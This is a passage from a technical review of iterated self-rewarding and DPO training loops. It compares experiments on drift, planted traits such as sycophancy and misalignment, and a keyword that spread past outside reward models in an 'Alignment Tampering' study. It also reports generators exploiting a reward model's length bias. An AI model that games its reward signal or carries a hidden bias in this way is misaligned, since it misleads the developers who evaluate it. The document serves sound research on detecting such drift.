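4. For each prompt, Kendall's τ measures the agreement. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The consistency rate C is the average of (τ + 1)/2 over all prompts.
5. The current version's best and worst candidates form a pair.
6. The generator trains on each pair with the original label at weight C and the reversed label at weight 1 − C.

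This loss is lowest when the generator prefers the chosen answer with probability C, so the log-ratios have a finite target, unlike in ordinary DPO with certain labels.

The table gives Llama-3's average accuracy on five sets of science, reasoning and mathematics questions. The outside scorer was a separate reward model, supplemented with the correct answers to the training questions.

| Stage | Self-scoring without CREAM | CREAM | Outside scorer |
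|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Preference round 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Preference round 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| Preference round 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% | – |
| Preference round 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% | – |
| Preference round 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% | – |

Without CREAM, the model's accuracy fell 12 points over the last four rounds. With it, accuracy peaked in the third round and then fell by only a point. CREAM also did better than a fixed weight that Wang and colleagues tuned by hand, which reached 81.3% in the second round.

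The results for the weaker Llama-2 are a better argument for an outside scorer. That model started at 49.4% and after two rounds was at 40.1% with plain self-scoring, 50.5% with CREAM and 59.4% with the outside scorer. CREAM prevented the drop but added only 1.1 points, compared with 10 for the outside scorer. Its self-generated labels weren't very accurate either, with at most 70% of pairs ranked correctly in the paper's tests.

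The paper's explanation is hard to reconcile with the first round, in which accuracy rose even though the average C was 0.39. At that value, the reversed labels had more weight than the original ones, and the target was to prefer the *rejected* answer 61% of the time. A rate below 0.5 also means that the two rankings disagreed more often than they would by chance, though Wang and colleagues describe 0.39 as acceptable.

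The likely cause is that the initial model's ranking in the first round uses plain log-probability instead of a log-ratio, because the initial model has no log-ratio with itself. The current version's log-ratio subtracts that log-probability, which tends to make the two rankings disagree. In that round, C is probably a poor measure of how reliable the labels are.

C was 0.92 in the second round and stayed above 0.8 afterwards, which Wang and colleagues present as a success. These values show that the rankings became stable, but a biased scorer can also be stable. A scorer that always prefers the longest answer would produce the same ranking in every round, so C would be 1 and CREAM would become ordinary DPO on length-biased pairs. The paper's "rewarding bias" is mostly overconfidence when ranking answers of similar quality, which is closer to noise than to scorer bias as defined here.

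An outside model can supply the second ranking instead of the previous version of the model being trained. In the first round, this raised Llama-2's average from 48.8% to 50.2% and left Llama-3's almost unchanged. Using an outside model is also the only variant that could expose a stable bias, provided the outside model doesn't share it.

### Agreement between a model's internal signals

A generator trained with DPO contains two scorers, its answer to a judging prompt and the log-ratio. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B for three rounds, following Yuan and colleagues, and found that the two scorers disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs. They disagreed about as often on pairs the model had just trained on as on new ones.

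Two coin flips also disagree half the time. If the two signals' errors are independent, they can agree on 50% of pairs only if at least one signal is no better than chance. The labels on those pairs would then be no more accurate than labels from the better signal alone. The self-generated labels seem to have been very noisy, at least in this small model.

Zhou and colleagues therefore train the signals to agree before relying on their agreement:

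1. The generator writes four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and two random ones form an unlabelled pair.
2. At every training step, both signals estimate the probability that the first answer is better. The judging signal is an average over two prompts and both orders of the answers, since judges are sensitive to wording and position.
3. If one signal is confident enough, a penalty pulls the other towards it and rewards confidence.
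4. DPO uses a pair only if both signals favour the same answer.
5. A correction subtracts a penalty for length from both signals.

They report a 14% improvement in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and better judging. This is more convincing than the same gain in ordinary win rate would be. But once training has pushed the two signals together, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. If one signal is wrong with high confidence, step 3 trains the other to make the same mistake, and step 4 then accepts the pair.

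### DICE and outside data

DICE, another method from 2024, also scores candidates with the DPO model's own log-ratio, but it adds two safeguards. It corrects the scores for length before choosing the pairs, which removes a bias the developer already knows about. It also mixes human preference data back into training. Because the generator didn't produce those labels, they can counteract biases that nobody has identified, as long as the human data doesn't contain the same biases. It might contain a preference for long answers, for example.

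Developers can also check the pairs for a known attribute by counting how often it appears only in the chosen answer and how often only in the rejected one. In the *Alignment Tampering* data, this count would have exposed the keyword before any training. The outside reward models looked safe when tested on answers with similar content.

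## What experiments over several rounds find

Most published training loops run for three to six rounds. Models usually improve a lot in the first two or three rounds and little after that, and some get worse. Whether a bias grows depends largely on how the preference pairs are made and what each round carries over from the previous one.

### Seven planted traits

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests whether a model's habits grow stronger when it trains on its own outputs. (Repeating an idempotent operation has no further effect.) Roe, Sanderson and colleagues planted a trait in a model, trained the next model on its outputs, and repeated the cycle. The seven traits were a mystical, gushing tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment (reckless financial advice) and pessimism about Nvidia shares.

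GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers to 12 fixed prompts per trait, from 1 to 100, both for the trait and for coherence. A run counted as amplification if

$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \ge 15$$

where s is the trait score, M_seed is the model with the planted trait and M_j is the model after cycle j. One high score in cycle four or later is enough, even if the trait then fades. A trait that starts above 85 can't qualify.

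Two of the three training regimes used imitation. Chat models were trained on their predecessor's answers to requests for advice, and base models on their predecessor's free-form documents. Each cycle normally restarted from the initial model, so only the text carried over from one cycle to the next.

Under imitation, the traits mostly held steady or faded. Document training produced 12 cases of amplification in 270 trials. In one chat experiment, the lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples, but with 26 it dropped to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. With more data the traits lasted longer, in one case for at least 20 cycles, but they didn't grow.

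The researchers also reran chat experiments that had shown amplification. With the same seeded model and new random seeds, 43 of 170 reruns amplified again, 36 of them for hopelessness. When they retrained the seeded model as well, only 1 of 170 did. Some decline was likely, because they had picked runs that came out high the first time. The retrained model often failed to acquire the trait, so the 1 in 170 result partly reflects how hard the traits were to plant.

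The third regime was DPO, on Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

1. In the first cycle, the chosen answers came from a set of 100 examples showing the trait, and the initial model wrote the rejected ones.
2. In later cycles, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones, for 40 to 160 pairs per cycle.
3. The latest model then trained on these pairs, with a frozen copy of itself as the reference.

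Amplification was reliable here. The bliss and lucky traits grew strongly, in some runs to an extreme, while misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely grew at all. The lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle.

### Continuing or restarting

When each DPO cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait's growth almost disappeared. The exception was a constant learning rate combined with a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. One restarted experiment used 600 pairs per cycle, the same total as five continued cycles of 120, so the amount of training alone doesn't explain the difference.

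Restarting changed both the starting weights and the reference model, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. In theory, a fixed reference is enough to stop a constant preference from compounding.

Continuing from the last model isn't enough to guarantee amplification either. When one model kept training on its own documents without restarts, no trait amplified significantly. In the hopelessness reruns that kept the original seeded model, the trait amplified in 16 of 30 cases with continued training and in 20 of 30 with restarts. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, amplification was reliable only when the weights carried over and the pairs pushed in the same direction every cycle, so their conclusion that it most likely comes from continual post-training is too broad.

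Reinforcement learning provides separate evidence for restarting. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter generator. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled new answers in place of human raters. A much smaller reward model learned from those labels, and the generator trained against this smaller model.

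The most robust version restarted the generator from the supervised model each round and trained the small reward model on all the labels collected so far. Versions that continued from the previous round's generator didn't recover from early over-optimization, and their average score from the large reward model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights led to steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

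Restarting the generator discards what it has learned, a limitation Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. Less was lost here because the reward model kept the progress from earlier rounds. A reward model can also preserve a bias, as in *Alignment Tampering*, where the keyword kept spreading even though the generator restarted every round.

### Coherent text with a growing trait

When imitation amplified a bias, it usually ruined the text. One model ended up writing little except emojis. Under DPO, the judge's coherence ratings mostly stayed high, but in the run the researchers examined most closely, sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle. A developer who looked only at these ratings could have missed the change.

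Roe and colleagues also measured how predictable the text was, using the branching factor:

$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} -\frac{1}{T_m}\log \pi(y_m \mid x)\right)$$

Here y_1 to y_5 are five sampled answers to prompt x, and T_m is the length of answer m in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that the next token is about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely ones. In the lucky experiment, the branching factor rose with the trait, so the model wasn't collapsing onto one stock answer. The branching factor fell sharply after the second or third cycle in three runs with a low β and at least 120 pairs per cycle, and those runs also lost much of their coherence.

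The branching factor, like entropy, doesn't measure meaning, so it could stay high even in a model that treated every question as a sign of good fortune.

### How much applies to a scored loop

These DPO experiments simulate users who always prefer the newest model, so the pairs favour anything the latest model does more often than the initial one. No scorer chose among candidates. Under the best-versus-worst rule, both answers come from the same model, and training shifts an attribute only if it correlates with the score.

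Suppose the initial model shows a trait in 5% of its answers. The table compares two kinds of preference pair. In the first, one answer comes from the latest model and the other from the initial model. In the second, both answers come from the latest model and are ranked by a scorer whose scores don't depend on the trait.

| Latest model's answers with the trait | Latest against initial: only in chosen / only in rejected | Latest model only: only in chosen / only in rejected |
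|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% / 4.5% | 9% / 9% |
| 50% | 47.5% / 2.5% | 25% / 25% |
| 90% | 85.5% / 0.5% | 9% / 9% |

When the initial model writes the rejected answers, the preference pairs push harder towards a trait as it spreads. In a scored loop, the pairs don't push towards a trait unrelated to the score, and they stop differing in a favoured trait as the candidates become alike. The speed and reliability of the amplification therefore don't transfer to scored loops, but it is probably still dangerous to carry the weights and reference model forward while the pairs keep pushing in one direction.

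In one variant, which is closer to a scored loop, the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier. Both answers in a pair therefore came from similar models, and the lucky trait still grew reliably. Roe and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper in which Ren and colleagues argue that training in rounds amplifies a model's existing biases, and support this with a DPO experiment on length.

### A reference merged from earlier models

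The reference can also lie between the initial model and the latest one. *TPMM-DPO*, by Fu and Xue, builds it by averaging the parameters of the models from all rounds so far:

$$\theta^* = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta_t, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

θ_t contains the parameters after round t. If three models have weights α of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and one parameter has the values 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 in them, its merged value is 1.62. The method freezes the models and trains only the weights, so that the merged model favours the chosen answers in the preference data. An added term rewards spreading the weight over several models. The merged model then serves as the reference for the next round, so the reference follows the generator at a distance.

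The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, with three rounds of DPO on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data. UltraRM-13B, an outside reward model, scored the new answers to form the pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates against answers from GPT-4.1-nano:

| Reference for the next round | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model (ordinary iterative DPO) | 28.7 | 23.4 |
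| Simple average of earlier models | – | 31.6 |
| Average with learned weights | – | 38.8 |

The researchers had flipped 10% of the preference labels at random, so the drop from 28.7 to 23.4 isn't evidence that ordinary iterative DPO fails in its third round. The paper's other main measure is the win rate against the supervised model, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. Ordinary iterative DPO's win rate rose from 56.8% to 61.5% and then fell to 59.7% with the flipped labels, but with clean labels it kept rising, from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9%.

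Random errors that mostly cancel within one round can apparently do lasting damage over several. Over-optimization is a less likely explanation, because it should have raised UltraRM's own score, but that score fell from 0.621 to 0.589 in the third round. rDPO, an existing loss that allows for a known rate of flipped labels, reached 65.9% without merging, close to the 68.4% reached with learned weights.

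Merging also helped when the labels were clean (70.8% against 63.9%), so it does more than offset label noise. Fu and Xue do not report a run that kept the supervised model as the reference for all three rounds, which would have been the simplest comparison.

### Fresh best-versus-worst pairs

The strongest positive result comes from Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 1,500 steps on 1,000 real user prompts. Athene-RM-8B, an outside reward model, picked the best and worst answers. One run made all its pairs before training, and the others regularly updated the model that wrote the candidates. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

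| Update of the model writing the candidates | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Never | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| Every step | 83.1% | 60.1% |

Neither judge was used to select the pairs, so the gain is probably not just a better fit to Athene's scores. The runs also had the same maximum number of steps, so this is close to a comparison of several short rounds with one long one. Fresh candidates clearly helped, but part of the difference may come from overfitting in the run with fixed pairs. One pass over the prompts took about 32 steps, so that run could train on the same pairs almost 50 times.

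The same experiment also shows drift. Answers grew longer as the model exploited Athene's tendency to score longer answers higher, and the researchers picked checkpoints by a length-corrected reward to limit this. Training on chat prompts alone, with an update every step, lowered accuracy on Math500 (a set of mathematics problems) from 47.4% to 35.0%, a loss that a chat benchmark alone would not have shown. Training on chat and mathematics together raised accuracy to 57.3%.

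### Where the gains run out

Other recent loops show gains that shrink or reverse:

- *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to put another model's internal activations into words, with up to six DPO rounds, each starting from the last model. The first few rounds brought large gains and later ones less. Outputs for different inputs stayed distinct, but repetition within each output grew.
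- *ImProver 2* (2026), which rewrites mathematical proofs, peaked in the second or third round depending on the measure. Its explanation is that the model had already learned the most useful kinds of rewrite.
- *BideDPO* (2025), on image generation, peaked in the third round and slipped slightly in the fourth. The researchers suspected that the model was fitting the quirks of their scoring system, but this was a hypothesis.
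- *POET* (2025) trained a model that rewrites prompts for image generators. All its measures rose for six rounds. After that, image quality fell while the match between image and text kept improving. Six rounds also used up the training prompts, so repeated data could explain the decline as well as accumulated bias.

Performance declined more sharply with R-Zero, a self-play method that doesn't use preference pairs. One model writes questions and another answers each one several times, and the second model's most common answer is treated as correct. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third iteration, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. An 8-billion-parameter model lost much less, falling from 54.7 to 53.1.

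R-Zero's questions had become repetitive. GPT-4o judged that the share of new questions equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, even though R-Zero's repetition penalty was falling. The penalty only compared the wording of questions within a batch, so the model could reduce it while reusing old problems. Because the model was trained to reduce this penalty, the fall was poor evidence that the questions were becoming less repetitive.

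The next table sets out the main experiments on repeated preference training.

| Experiment | Rounds | What sets the labels | Reference model | Data in each round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, regular updates | 150 to 1,500 updates | Athene-RM-8B, best against worst | Fixed or updated, depending on the run | New answers to the same prompts | Large gain with outside judges, but longer answers and weaker mathematics |
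| *TPMM-DPO*, ordinary DPO, clean labels | 3 | UltraRM-13B | Latest model | New answers | Gains in every round |
| *TPMM-DPO*, ordinary DPO, 10% flipped | 3 | UltraRM-13B plus random flips | Latest model | New answers | Peak in round 2 |
| *TPMM-DPO*, merged reference, 10% flipped | 3 | UltraRM-13B plus random flips | Weighted average of earlier models | New answers | Gains in every round |
| Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | At least 4 | Latest model's answer always wins | Latest model | New answers from the latest and initial models | Lucky and bliss grow strongly |
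| Roe and colleagues, restarted DPO | At least 4 | Latest model's answer always wins | Initial model | New answers from the latest and initial models | Little or no growth |
| Wolf and colleagues, restarted PPO | 4 | Large reward model, imitated by a small one | Supervised model | New answers added to all old labels | Steady gains that shrink after round 3 |
| Wolf and colleagues, continued PPO | 4 | Large reward model, imitated by a small one | Latest model | New answers plus a sample of old labels | No recovery from over-optimization |

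Training worked well over hundreds of updates with an outside reward model but not over three rounds with some flipped labels, so the number of rounds alone predicts little. None of these experiments is the most direct test of whether bias compounds, which would be to track a known scorer bias through many rounds of best-versus-worst DPO while varying only the reference model.

### Telling drift from improvement

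When the loop's own scorer gives rising scores, the answers may be getting better, fitting the scorer's biases better, or both. An outside judge can help distinguish the two. *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses one language model to label the pairs and a different one to evaluate the result. *TPMM-DPO* uses UltraRM both to form the pairs and to provide the "gold" reward, so only its GPT-4.1-nano comparisons are independent of the selection. If the scorer and the outside judge come from the same model family, they may share a bias, and a sample of human ratings is then a useful check.

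Judges can also favour an output because of its position in the comparison. *Reels-RSI* (2026) improved a program that makes explainer videos and asked a judge to compare the old and new versions. The judge picked the new version in all 48 comparisons where it came second, but in only 14 of the 24 where it came first. When the judge rated each video separately, the new version was 0.8 points ahead on a scale from 20 to 100, a difference that could easily be chance. Each comparison should therefore be run in both orders.

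A length-controlled win rate removes much of the judge's length bias but leaves other biases, such as a preference for bullet points. It comes from a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length between answers and estimates how often each side would win if they were equally long. Average length and sentence length are also worth reporting, since the judge's coherence ratings fell only a little in the DPO run whose sentences became shorter.

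The test prompts should stay the same from round to round so that changes in their difficulty don't hide progress. In the loop that Li and colleagues developed to replace R-Zero, the question writer aims for problems that the current model solves about half the time. Accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 47.5% to 60.5%, but the model entering each round solved about the same share of that round's new questions, 47.5% in the first round and 47.0% in the fifth.

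The best round's score tends to be partly luck, so its result should be measured on different prompts from those used to choose it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect for MIPROv2, a program that searches for better instructions without training the model. On the 16 examples used for choosing, the apparent gains were 38.8 points on one classification task and 18.8 on another, compared with 19.2 and 1.2 on 600 other examples. The error would be much smaller when choosing among three or four rounds with a larger test set, but it could still matter if the rounds differ by only a point or two.

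These tests look at the trained generator, but counting a suspect attribute in the pairs can reveal a bias earlier. If c pairs have it only in the chosen answer and r pairs only in the rejected one, two quantities are useful:

$$\text{net push} = \frac{c-r}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{one-sidedness} = \frac{c}{c+r}$$

The net push falls as the attribute spreads to all outputs, even if the selection stays equally biased. In *Alignment Tampering*, the net push for the keyword fell while its one-sidedness stayed above 99%. With 1,000 pairs that differ in the attribute, one-sidedness has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 55% is clear evidence of a push. For length, the equivalent measures are the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers and the share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen.

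A one-sided attribute may still be a real part of quality, as correctness is in mathematics problems. A developer can test this by adding or removing the attribute, keeping the rest of the answer the same, and asking outside judges or people which version is better. If they prefer neither version but the attribute keeps spreading in answers to the fixed prompts, the generator is drifting.
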